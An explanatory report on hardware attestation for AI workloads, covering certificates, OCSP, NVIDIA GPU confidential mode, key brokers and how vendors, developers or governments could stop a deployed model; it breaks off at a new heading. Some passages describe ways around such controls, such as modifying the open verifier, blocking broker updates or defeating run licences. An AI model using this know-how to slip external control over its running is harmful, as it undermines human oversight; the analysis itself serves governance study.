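# Hardware attestation for AI workloads and outside control over whether a deployed system runs

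## What hardware attestation is and where an outside authority can enter

Hardware attestation is a process in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it has loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check both. Without it, a person who sends data to a remote machine cannot see what the machine is or what it runs. Organisations that run AI systems use attestation mainly to protect models and data on hardware that another company operates. Chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers hold most of the keys, certificates and lists of approved software that the check depends on, and each company is subject to the law of its own country. The question is whether such an outside company, or a government behind it, can stop a deployed AI system or keep it from coming back after a restart.

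For example, a hospital might use an AI model to read chest scans, running it on a server with an AI chip rented from a cloud company. The hospital is the deployer, meaning it runs the system and answers for its use. A developer in another country owns the model and delivers it encrypted to keep the hospital and the cloud company from copying it. The server needs the decryption key each time it starts, and the developer sends the key only to a genuine chip running software the developer has approved.

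### How a chip proves what it is

The proof begins with a pair of keys, which are large, mathematically linked numbers. The private key stays inside the chip, and the public key can go to anyone. The chip uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, since changing a single character makes the check fail. The glossary entry *digital signature* from NIST, the US standards institute, says that a signature protects authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality, which means it does not hide the message.

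The developer now knows that some key signed the statement, but not whose key it was. A certificate shows who owns the key. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) defines certificates as data structures that bind public keys to their owners, with a trusted authority's signature on the binding. In the hospital's case, the chipmaker signs a certificate for the chip's key. To check the chipmaker's signature, the developer may need a second certificate, and a third for that one, until the chain reaches a key that the developer already holds and trusts. For attestation, this is normally the key in the chipmaker's root certificate, but the profile also allows chains that start from an authority in the user's own domain, which in some environments is the one that people trust most.

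Every certificate has an expiry date, and its issuer can revoke it earlier, for instance if someone steals the private key. A checker can learn of a revocation in two main ways. The issuer can publish a signed list of revoked serial numbers every hour, day or week, so a revocation may take that long to reach everyone. Or the checker can ask online about a certificate's status, through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) specifies three definitive answers: good, revoked and unknown.

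The protocol allows a revocation to be a temporary hold. A checker that has asked about a certificate does not accept it until an answer arrives, so a missing answer can have the same effect as a refusal. If an authority's own key has leaked, the answering service may report every certificate from that authority as revoked, so one decision can reach every chip below it in the chain. However, the protocol described by Santesson and colleagues also lets the service sign answers in advance, each with a time by which newer information will be available, so a checker that keeps a recent answer can continue to work through a short outage.

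Certificates establish which chip is speaking for the server. What the server has loaded is a separate matter, and measured boot records it. A computer starts in stages: as Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, sets out the sequence, built-in read-only code loads firmware, firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the core of the operating system, on which applications run. Before one stage hands over to the next, it computes a hash of the next stage's code. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes at all. The machine then folds this fingerprint into a protected register:

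new value = hash(old value + fingerprint of the next stage)

Each value depends on everything before it, so software that loads later cannot remove an earlier entry without leaving a mismatch. The chip sends out a signed statement, called evidence, that includes the final values as measurements.

Measured boot leaves a record for later verification but does not judge the next component, as *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* explains, so it blocks nothing. Secure Boot, a different feature of most modern computers, checks programs against lists of allowed and banned signers and hashes during start-up and blocks those that fail. According to the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), Secure Boot has no mechanism of its own to attest its state to an outside party.

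No earlier stage measures the first one, so its soundness has to be assumed. Engineers call such a starting point a root of trust, which one of NIST's definitions describes as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". In an AI chip, it consists of a key, which the manufacturer fused into the silicon, and the circuitry around that key. Who controlled the key's creation matters a great deal because, as Gloria Z points out, anyone who has the key, or can certify another one, could in principle produce valid reports for any measurements without possessing the chip.

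Attestation is usually used for confidential computing. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines this as the protection of data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Such an environment is an isolated area of the machine that gives some assurance that outsiders, including system administrators and the hardware's owner, can neither view the data in it nor alter the data or code. The cloud company could therefore host the hospital's scans without being able to read them, but it could still switch the server off. The Consortium places attacks on availability outside the threat model of current hardware, so confidential computing does not guarantee that the work will keep running.

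### Who checks and who decides

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties in this exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical specifications for the internet, issued it as RFC 9334, the number engineers usually cite. It is an informational document, not a standard, but its vocabulary fits most systems in use.

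| Role | Task | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The rented server and its AI chip |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence, often with a certificate | The chipmaker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved software should produce | The chipmaker for firmware and drivers, the developer for its own programs |
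| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and reports a result | A service of the chipmaker, the cloud company or the developer |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The developer's key server |

The verifier sends the server a challenge, usually an unpredictable number. The chip gathers its measurements, signs them together with the challenge and returns both. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, reduces the appraisal to three checks: whether the signature leads back through the manufacturer's certificates, whether the measurements match a trusted list, and whether the challenge is the fresh one and not a replay. If all three succeed, the developer has good reason to think that the approved software started on a genuine chip. The checks do not show whether the model reads scans well, and Bicakci states explicitly that attestation does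 not certify a good decision.

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the policy the verifier applies to the evidence from the policy the relying party applies to the verifier's result. The second policy determines whether the system is allowed to run. If a check fails, the developer could withhold the key, or release it and send the hospital a warning. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article from another industry body, notes that attestation has no effect on security if the results go into a log that nobody reads. It also warns that one bad signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned. Under a strict policy, a faulty measurement would cause an outage.

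According to Birkholz and colleagues, the relying party treats the attester as compliant only after receiving an authentic result that satisfies the relying party's policy. They list three ways the process can fail when the attester must fetch its result from the verifier: the evidence may fail the verifier's policy, the result may fail the relying party's policy, or the verifier may be unreachable. In the last case, the hospital's server does not receive the key even though nobody has found anything wrong with the server.

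An attestation result describes the machine only at the moment when the chip produced the evidence. A server that already holds the decryption key in memory can keep working until it has to attest again, so it is often most exposed to outside control when it restarts. A designer can also require repeated attestation while the machine is running. RFC 9334 gives the example of a watchdog timer in a protected part of a device, which forces a reboot if it stops receiving regular, fresh attestation results. The timer is meant to defend against malware that holds machines to ransom by preventing them from rebooting. A missing result can therefore interrupt a running machine, provided that someone has built the machine to react that way.

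One organisation can hold several roles, and a deployer can take some of them in-house. The hospital, or a group of hospitals, could run its own verifier. Birkholz and colleagues also describe owners who run their own endorser, which vouches only for the devices they own, or who add the keys of particular devices directly to the verifier's list of trusted keys. A verifier requires trusted endorsements and reference values as well as fresh evidence, according to a 2026 draft on a format for reference values, one of the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. A deployer that runs its own verifier therefore no longer depends on someone else's verification service, but it still depends on whoever signs the data the verifier reads.

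### Four routes to a cut-off

An issuer can withhold certificates or reference values. If the chipmaker revokes the chip's certificate, or never publishes reference values for a new driver, a verifier that requires them cannot return a good result. Much of this is ordinary maintenance. The Confidential Computing Consortium describes how a machine can fail after the discovery of a flaw, because its evidence no longer matches the latest expected values, and regain trust after an update. The hospital may be unable to tell a security measure from a hostile refusal until the issuer explains its action or supplies the update.

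Whoever holds a model's key can refuse to release it. RFC 9334 includes among its uses a manufacturer's service that releases a model, or the key to a model already on the device, after attestation succeeds. A failed check gives the developer a technical reason to refuse, but the developer can also change its policy or stop responding to key requests while the hospital's server passes every check.

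A chip could be designed to require a run licence, a signed and expiring permission that it would check before running at full speed. Run licences are a design proposal and are not part of attestation as deployed today. Secure Boot is a partial precedent because it already blocks unacceptable software locally, but it doesn't check whether the machine still has permission to operate. The NSA also notes that owners can customise Secure Boot to take decisions about which software is acceptable away from vendors. A run licence would be of little use to a regulator if owners could take control of it in the same way.

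Finally, a government can order a provider to stop service. The cloud company closes the hospital's account, or the developer ends its contract with the hospital. This doesn't require cryptography, and it works just as well against systems that have never used attestation. A government could also direct its order at a certificate issuer or key holder, which would carry it out through attestation. Of the four routes, only withholding certificates or reference values and withholding model keys use attestation as it is deployed today.

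### Four views of the same machinery

The Trusted Computing Group and others who see attestation as protection for the deployer claim that it gives customers continuing proof that the machines running their sensitive work are genuine and behave correctly. Supporters of using chips to enforce rules claim that hardware can restrict and monitor AI more reliably than promises can, and Gloria Z adds that it might do so without exposing users' private data. Opponents of any remote control hold that NVIDIA's processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* puts it. Those who want control in their own jurisdiction claim that a deployer is protected from a foreign cut-off only if the keys, certificates and services are under a law it can accept.

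These positions conflict less than they appear to because they concern different adversaries. Attestation can protect the hospital from a prying cloud company while leaving it exposed to the chipmaker that issues the certificates. Even if NVIDIA's denial is true of its chips, a developer can still disable the hospital's model by withholding the key. Gloria Z offers some support for local control, and thinks it is probably unacceptable for parties to an international treaty to rely only on hardware vendors from one country. A hospital choosing a supplier has less at stake than states that suspect each other of cheating, but in both cases trust is concentrated in a few vendors' root keys.

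### What the evidence can settle

Specifications and program code can show what a component does when the answer to an attestation check is negative or missing, and whether it accepts an old answer, but not whether a deployer has turned the check on or anyone has used it to stop a system. Laboratory attacks test whether someone with access to the hardware can forge the proof. A successful forgery weakens attestation as both protection and enforcement, since an owner who can deceive a customer about the software on a chip can probably deceive a regulator too. Field use, such as checking where chips are, shows how well a method works in ordinary operation.

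Outages, expired certificates and retired services are the closest thing to a natural experiment on dependence. They show what stops working when a system can't get an answer it needs from outside, and how long recovery takes, though the harm is usually unintended. Cut-offs ordered by governments are deliberate, and can show that a state was willing to act and that a provider complied. But a closed cloud account is not evidence that anyone can or would use chip certificates for the same purpose. Legal texts establish which orders a government may give and to whom, but not whether it will give them or whether engineers could carry them out. Design studies can identify what a chip with a run licence would need and how an owner might defeat it, but only a working chip could show that the design works in practice.

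## How an AI accelerator proves its state, from specifications and code

Suppose the AI chip in the hospital's rented server is an NVIDIA GPU. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many calculations in parallel, which suits AI models. NVIDIA sold the first GPUs with confidential computing in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and kept the feature in the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200. The company publishes the code of its verifier and part of its driver but keeps most of the chip's firmware secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), at IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct much of the process from outside. Their paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describes the H100 and is the main source for the steps below.

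To do confidential computing, the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the server's main processor (the CPU) encrypts so that the cloud company can't read it. NVIDIA's driver, the program through which other software uses the GPU, runs inside this virtual machine. The cloud company could tap the link between the driver and the GPU, so the two have to encrypt what they send each other.

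### From the fused key to the result

The manufacturer permanently burns a unique device identity key into each GPU's fuses. As far as Gu and colleagues could establish, only one small security processor inside the GPU can access this key. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the key, so the chip's identity traces back to NVIDIA's root certificate.

When the GPU starts, it checks the signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The driver supplies some of this firmware, which is usually bundled with driver releases. Unlike measured boot, this check blocks firmware that lacks a valid signature, and it does not require a network connection. The GPU then combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

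During start-up, the driver and the GPU also open an encrypted session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authentication between devices. They agree on a master secret and derive all later keys from it. An H100 uses 44 of these keys, with separate ones for commands, data entering the GPU and data leaving it.

Attestation starts when a verifier sends the GPU a fresh random number as a challenge. The verifier also collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the ones for its attestation key and its identity key, and the driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. The provisioner certificate belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signs device identities. A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier discards the driver's copy and uses its own. It then checks the signatures up the chain to the root.

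Next, the verifier asks NVIDIA's OCSP service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. Each query contains a random number too. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists everything the verifier reports, includes an entry for whether the number in the OCSP answer matches the one in the query. A match shows that the answer is fresh, because an answer signed in advance couldn't contain a number the verifier had just chosen.

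If the certificates are in order, the verifier requests the report. It consists of 64 records and a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware). Each record contains a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The GPU signs the report with the attestation key.

The verifier uses the version numbers to request two files of expected hashes from NVIDIA's RIM service, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It checks each file's signature and certificate chain, again with OCSP queries. It then compiles a list of allowed values from the two files and compares the measurements with that list. If any measurement doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

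The result is a set of claims, most of which have the value true or false, and one overall verdict. Intel (2026) includes a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs in the documentation of its attestation service. The device certificates in the sample expire on the last day of 9999, but the certificates for the reference values expire in October and December 2027. NVIDIA would probably have to reissue the reference values under newer certificates for the same server to keep passing after that.

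| What the check relies on | When NVIDIA supplies it |
|---|---|
| Identity key and device certificate | Once, at manufacture |
| Signed firmware | With each release |
| Encrypted session and signed report | Never; the driver and the GPU produce them |
| Certificate status | At each attestation, through the OCSP service |
| Reference values | At each attestation, through the RIM service |

Only the last two require an answer from NVIDIA while the hospital's server is starting.

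### The ready state and who sets it

With confidential mode on, the GPU accepts no work until it is marked as ready. NVIDIA states in its attestation software documentation that the GPU "is not automatically marked Ready after attestation", and that the user or the control plane (the software an operator uses to manage its machines) must set the state explicitly. An administrator can do this with one command.

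The security company CENSUS encountered the ready state when it tested H100 GPUs with Intel CPUs on Google Cloud. According to CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the virtual machine had to set the state again after every reboot before any work could run. The state does not appear in the attestation report. In CENSUS's procedure, the server confirmed that the GPU was ready before attesting it, so the ready state can't have depended on that attestation.

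The decision therefore belongs to whoever administers the confidential virtual machine. For the hospital, this could be its own staff or a contractor that runs the control plane. An administrator can write a script that sets the ready state only after attestation succeeds, so that the GPU stays idle if NVIDIA doesn't respond, but the administrator can also remove that requirement. The developer who owns the model has no equivalent control on the GPU and would have to withhold the decryption key instead.

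Asad and Grunseid (2026) contradict this in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, writing that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. If so, a failed attestation would disable confidential mode from inside the chip, and NVIDIA's answers would directly control that mode. However, Gu and colleagues, who traced the driver's code, report that key agreement happens during start-up, before attestation, and NVIDIA's instructions leave the last step to the user. Asad and Grunseid were measuring speed and did not audit any security property, so Gu and colleagues' account is probably more reliable, at least for the H100.

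### Local and remote verification

A deployer can send the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA or appraise it on its own machine. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), part of a suite with the RIM and OCSP services, appraises the evidence in the cloud and returns a signed result. The local verifier is an open-source program that the deployer can run inside the confidential virtual machine. The current versions of both return the same set of claims.

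Intel's attestation service supports both local and remote verification, and Intel explains that the local verifier replaces only the call to NRAS. The local verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from two other NVIDIA services. Two of NVIDIA's claims record whether the verifier could fetch the driver and VBIOS files from the RIM service. Running the verifier locally therefore helps if only NRAS is down, but not if all three services are down or NVIDIA decides to stop answering.

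The local verifier's code is open, so a deployer could modify it to accept saved files or skip the status queries. The modified verifier would be enough where the deployer is also the relying party, such as a hospital that checks its own server before loading its own data. It wouldn't satisfy a model developer who insists on a result from a verifier the developer trusts.

A request to NRAS can include an access key that NVIDIA issues to its customers. Intel strongly recommends using a key in production systems, warning that NVIDIA does not guarantee any level of availability for requests without one and may limit how many it handles. A deployer who follows this advice must remain an NVIDIA customer as well as have a working network connection.

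### Joining the GPU's proof to the CPU's

GPU attestation covers the GPU's firmware and configuration, but it does not show that the driver at the other end of the link is sound. CENSUS notes that a malicious driver could tamper with the setup of the encrypted session even when the GPU's own firmware is genuine. The CPU has to cover this gap, which it can do by measuring the virtual machine in which the driver runs.

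On Intel processors, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) does this. The virtual machine first obtains a local report with measurements of Intel's TDX software, of its own initial contents and of the later stages of its start-up. The report also has 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill with any data. A signing program outside the virtual machine then turns this report into a signed "quote", which anyone can check against Intel's root certificate. For the driver itself, CENSUS recommends an additional mechanism that verifies the files on the virtual machine's disk. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX, in which the CPU signs a report with measurements from start-up and a verifier checks the signature with the vendor's certificates. NVIDIA supports its confidential GPUs on both.

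Two valid proofs could still come from two different machines. CENSUS used the free space in the TDX report to tie them together:

1. The client sends a random number to the server.
2. The server creates a new certificate for its network connection and puts the random number and a hash of the certificate into the TDX report.
3. The client checks the signed quote and compares the hash with the certificate it has received.
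4. The client opens an encrypted connection, confirms that the server is using the same certificate, and asks for the GPU's attestation over that connection.
5. If the GPU's result satisfies the client's policy, the client uploads its work over the same connection.

The client now knows that the GPU's result came through the virtual machine whose measurements it checked.

Intel's Trust Authority service combines the two checks in a single request. It appraises the TDX quote itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS and includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own. CENSUS couldn't use this method on Google Cloud in April 2025 because of compatibility problems. By June 2026, Intel's documentation listed it as the preferred method, with the H100 and B200 among the supported GPUs. The combined request saves work but makes Intel's result depend on NVIDIA's. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues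 no result for the combined request, even if nothing is wrong with the CPU. A long delay can have the same effect, since the random number may expire before NVIDIA replies. Using the local GPU verifier with Trust Authority reduces this risk.

NVIDIA's confidential mode now supports several GPUs, according to the later version of Gu and colleagues' paper. Some older texts describe it as limited to one GPU, which was true of the software they first tested, so they attached only one of their server's eight H100s to the virtual machine. Intel's service now accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in one request and returns an overall verdict with separate details for each. Hopper's multi-GPU mode still has a weakness, because it does not encrypt data passing directly between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. Blackwell does encrypt this data, and Asad and Grunseid ran eight B200s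 this way.

### What the closed firmware hides

Gu and colleagues could not observe the chip's internals directly, so they combined several kinds of indirect evidence. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record each interaction with the GPU's security processors. They observed some of the closed software's activity by substituting altered libraries. They then compared their findings with NVIDIA's patents.

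In one experiment, Gu and colleagues acted as an attacker who controls the host machine and tries to read the GPU's control registers, which are small storage locations for settings and status. Their program attempted about 4.2 million reads with confidential mode off and the same number with it on. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.02% (1,042 locations) returned something else, and the rest gave errors. This suggests that the GPU's internal firewall works largely as NVIDIA describes. But NVIDIA has not published what the 1,042 locations do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain why those locations need to stay readable.

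They also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves some surrounding data unencrypted, including pointers to the next command. An attacker on the host could change these pointers to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The team reported all its findings to NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's engineers said in a talk that one of the GPU's security processors handles attestation, but the company's patents assign it to another, and the researchers could not settle the technical details. They also could not see exactly how one processor starts the next during start-up, and they rated the protection of data in CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for running programs on its GPUs, as unknown.

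For outside control, these blind spots matter more than the leaks. NVIDIA signs the firmware that determines whether the GPU starts. Gu and colleagues report no hidden condition in it, such as an expiry date or a remote command, but they studied confidentiality and integrity, and their threat model excluded availability. NVIDIA's assurance that its chips contain no kill switch may well be true, but outsiders can't confirm it by reading published code.

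### What confidential mode costs

A large loss of speed would discourage deployers from using confidential mode, and early results were not encouraging. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran AI models on one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs. They compared each workload with and without confidential computing on the same hardware and disks, changing only the GPUs' confidential mode and the virtual machine's TDX protection.

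| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, adapted software | Usually under 1% |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, same model, short outputs | About 14% |
| One GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% |

The calculations inside the GPU lose almost no speed. The cost arises where commands or data cross an encrypted boundary. Submitting one piece of work to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without confidential mode and 15.7 with it, so for a single GPU the delay at each step of generating text is roughly:

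extra time per step = number of submissions × 12 microseconds

In one test, the widely used program vLLM made about 185 submissions per step, which gives an expected delay of about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on top of a normal step of 4.51 milliseconds. Software that bundles the submissions avoids most of this delay. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds further overhead, which software can reduce but not eliminate. This overhead explains the higher figure for training, where the GPUs exchange data constantly.

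Schambach and colleagues measured a much larger loss, between 35% and 63% of throughput, when running a smaller model on a single H200. The gap between the two studies probably comes more from software and workload than from the chip. Asad and Grunseid measured similar losses with unmodified software, and in both studies the fixed overhead mattered less when the GPU did more computation per step. A hospital that switches on confidential mode with standard software could therefore lose a third of its capacity without realising that most of the loss is avoidable.

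The Blackwell benchmark excludes attestation time. Schambach and colleagues found that a joint check of a TDX virtual machine and an H200 took an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs. Their set-up was favourable because the verifier ran on the same host, Intel's certificate data was already cached locally, and the verifier skipped both the full check of the CPU's quote and any GPU measurements it did not recognise. Even if a complete check over the internet took ten times as long, repeating it every hour would use about 0.3% of the hour. Speed is therefore no real obstacle to requiring regular attestation, but hourly checks would need NVIDIA's services to be available every hour and not only at start-up.

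### Accelerators from other makers

These details don't automatically apply to other companies' chips. AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, attests an AMD CPU and the virtual machine running on it, but not an AMD GPU in the same server. Researchers have built confidential computing into other kinds of AI chip, including one from the British company Graphcore, but each design has its own keys and procedure.

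Vendors differ predictably in who would hold the roles. Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own clouds, so the company that vouches for the chip would usually also operate it. AMD and Huawei, like NVIDIA, sell chips that others operate, which separates the two roles. For a deployer, the biggest difference between AMD and Huawei is the issuing jurisdiction, which is the United States for AMD and China for Huawei.

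### How far documents and code can be trusted

Documentation can be out of date. According to NVIDIA's list of claims, the check on a GPU's architecture is valid only for Hopper and the older Ampere generation, but two Blackwell GPUs pass that check in Intel's sample result. Someone who relied on the list alone would wrongly conclude that a Blackwell GPU fails attestation.

Published code is better evidence than a description only if it is the same version the machine runs. Small differences in version can matter. When CENSUS installed a newer NVIDIA driver than the one in the deployment guide, the virtual machine crashed. The verifier's code also can't show what the closed firmware will do with a GPU that fails verification.

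The signed report covers only what its designers chose to measure. CENSUS found that it omits the ready state. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) adds that NVIDIA's attestation does not show where a machine is, which matters to a government that wants to restrict chips by country.

An easy experiment would supply the most useful missing facts about the ready state. A tester could block the OCSP and RIM services, let the attestation fail, set the GPU to ready anyway and submit a job. NVIDIA's documentation implies that the job would run. The procedure at CENSUS suggests the same for an H100 with 2025 software, because the GPU was ready before the attestation took place. The experiment would be worth doing separately on Blackwell, where NVIDIA has moved some security functions to a different processor.

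## How attestation decides whether a protected model can be decrypted

An administrator can set the hospital's GPU to ready, but the GPU is of little use while the model on the disk is still encrypted. A developer who withholds the decryption key can therefore keep the model from starting, even on servers the hospital owns. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, or template design, for this arrangement. According to its *Introduction*, a provider whose model runs on a customer's premises "retains exclusive control of model weights", the numbers a model learns in training. Control of the weights matters because anyone who can copy them and the code that runs them has the model.

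The architecture uses Kubernetes, a common program for starting software on a group of servers and restarting it after failures. Two open-source projects, Kata Containers and Confidential Containers, run each pod (the unit that Kubernetes starts) in a small confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* dates the first general release, which supports the H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, to May 2026. A version based on Red Hat's software was still a preview for confidential GPUs. Testing is free, but production use requires a licence from NVIDIA.

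### From an encrypted file to a running model

The developer packages and signs the program that runs the model, known as the workload image, then encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The companies that supply and operate the platform register reference values for the approved software and GPU state. After that, in a shortened version of the sequence in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, each start goes like this:

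1. Kubernetes starts the pod inside a measured confidential virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine requests the model's key from a key broker, the service that hands out keys.
3. The broker sends back a random number. The virtual machine collects evidence about the CPU, the GPU and its own software, tied to that number.
4. An attestation service compares the evidence with the reference values, and the broker applies the release policy.
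5. If the policy allows it, the broker sends the key into the virtual machine.
6. The workload decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

*KBS Attestation Protocol*, the specification for the exchange with the broker, protects the decryption key on its way to the virtual machine. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and includes a hash of the public key in the evidence that the CPU signs. The broker encrypts its reply so that only the matching private key, which never leaves the virtual machine, can decrypt it. The CPU's report also includes a hash of the GPU's evidence, so nobody can replace that evidence in transit with evidence from another GPU.

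NVIDIA's architecture uses Trustee, a broker that the Confidential Containers project maintains. The project's *Attestation with Trustee* describes the two policies that Trustee applies. The attestation policy compares the measurements with the reference values and gives each device a rating, such as "affirming" or "contraindicated". The resource policy determines whether that rating is good enough to release the requested key. Both policies are short text files, and a strict resource policy can be little more than a rule to refuse every request unless the CPU's rating is "affirming".

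The default resource policy accepts any request from real confidential hardware, whatever software is running there, so a developer who left it in place could give the key to a modified program that copies the weights. The configuration template in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is stricter and calls for an affirming rating that covers both the CPU's and the GPU's reference values.

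A broker can refuse a request because the evidence is faulty or because of the policy alone, and its reply may not show which. In a test exercise from NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a request without genuine hardware evidence receives the answer "Access denied by policy". A hospital that received this message would know that the broker was working and had refused its request, but not why.

### Who can change the policy

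NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives the model provider control of the workload image, the encrypted weights, the approved measurements and the policy for the model's key. A separate "key-release authority" controls the reference values, the broker's policies and the key store. The developer could fill this role itself or leave it to a company that both sides trust. The platform operator, here the hospital's IT department or its contractor, runs the servers and the network.

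Confidential Containers allows the broker to run on a local server, at a trusted third party or inside another protected environment. Hosting it at the hospital would remove one dependence on the internet, but developers have good reason to object because an administrator of the broker's machine could read the model's key. By default, Trustee stores its secrets as ordinary files. Running the broker in its own confidential container would address this, and the project is developing official support for doing so.

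Wherever the broker runs, changing its policies requires an administrator's private key. Whoever has that key can replace either policy from another machine with one command, and one built-in option denies all requests. Each virtual machine can also carry a measured identifier from start-up, so a developer could use a policy to refuse one hospital and continue to serve the rest.

If the hospital hosted the broker and the developer held the administrator's key, the developer would have to send policy changes over the network. In principle, the hospital could block the connection and continue under the old policy, unless the developer had written an expiry date into it. A contract that specifies only who hosts the broker, or only who holds the key, therefore leaves it unclear who has control.

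The hospital still decides whether the servers run. It can restart, move or delete a pod, and NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* preserves these powers in an emergency. But emergency access never includes the model's key. If staff change a measured component while fixing a problem, the broker will not release the key until someone has reviewed and registered the new measurement.

Routine updates can also prevent decryption. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires new reference values after a change to the firmware, the driver or the confidential virtual machine. A hospital that urgently needs to install a security patch may therefore have to wait for the developer's approval, or install the patch and find that the model won't start. This can happen because the developer is slow to respond, even if it never refuses approval.

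Other companies can also delay a workload's start. NVIDIA's *Attestation* notes that Trustee sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's remote attestation service by default. The broker may keep its keys in a cloud service such as Microsoft's Azure Key Vault. NVIDIA's configuration template also lists connections to the registry that stores the workload image and to NVIDIA's source of certificate and reference data, although a local cache can replace NVIDIA's source. The general release doesn't cover keeping a spare broker ready, so the operator is responsible for that.

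### When a refusal takes effect

A developer's refusal could stop the model within minutes or have no effect for years, depending on how the server keeps the key.

| Design | When a refusal takes effect | If the broker is down |
|---|---|---|
| Key released once and kept | When the hospital needs a new key, for example for a replacement server | Installed servers keep working and can restart |
| Key released at every start | At the next start | Running copies continue, but new ones can't start |
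| Short lease | When the current lease runs out | Running copies stop when their leases run out |

NVIDIA's architecture releases the key at every start. In one test in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the model provider disables the key. Decryption should then fail during start-up, and the service "does not run with stale access". In another test, the broker or the key store is down, and the workload must again fail to start. A copy that is already running should continue in both cases, because its weights are in memory and it doesn't need the key again.

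A running model may not continue for long, however, because starts are frequent in Kubernetes. A new virtual machine has to start and request the key again whenever a server reboots, staff replace a pod to update its software, or an operator moves work to another machine. Adding a second copy of the model to handle a busy morning also requires the key. A hospital with one stable server might not notice a refusal for months, while one that adds and removes copies every day would notice within hours.

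The other two designs are possible with similar parts, but NVIDIA's documents do not describe them. A server could keep a key after one release by sealing it. Sealing, a feature of many trusted execution environments, encrypts a secret so that only the same machine, usually with the same software, can recover it. The developer would then have no control over an ordinary restart, but would regain some control when the hospital replaced the server, wanted a new version of the model or installed an update that broke the seal. Revoking the chip's certificate would not affect a server that never had to attest again.

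Deleting an expired key doesn't remove weights that are already decrypted, so to enforce a short lease, the program running the model would have to stop and erase them when the lease ran out. It would also need a clock that the hospital couldn't turn back. The developer supplies this program as part of the signed image, so the hospital couldn't remove the timer without changing the measurement and losing the key. The watchdog timer in RFC 9334, which reboots a device that stops receiving fresh attestation results, works on the same principle.

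The length of the lease sets both the speed of a cut-off and the system's tolerance of outages. If a lease lasts L hours and the server renews it every r hours, the time left when the broker stops answering is:

between L − r and L hours

With a 24-hour lease and hourly renewal, the model would keep running for 23 to 24 hours, whether the developer had refused renewal or its data centre had lost power. A developer who wants to be able to stop a stolen or misused model within ten minutes would therefore have to accept that a ten-minute outage could stop the model for every customer.

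After a successful attestation, Trustee gives the virtual machine a token that it can use for further requests. The sample settings in Confidential DevHub's *Configure the Trustee operator* make this token valid for five minutes. When it expires, the virtual machine has to attest again before it can obtain another secret, but it keeps the secrets it already has, so the expiry time doesn't act as a lease on them. In the exchanges that the protocol sets out, the virtual machine always sends the first message, so the broker has no way to withdraw a key it has released.

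A developer could also build a stop into the workload image without using the broker. NVIDIA's threat model explicitly excludes malicious images from the model provider. Attestation would confirm that the hospital was running the image the developer had approved, even if that image contained a hidden timer. NVIDIA suggests that sensitive deployments may still need a source code review, an outside audit or a reproducible build, which lets someone else compile the source and check that it produces the same image. A hospital worried about a cut-off should probably check for timers as well as data leaks in such a review.

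### Proof of which model ran
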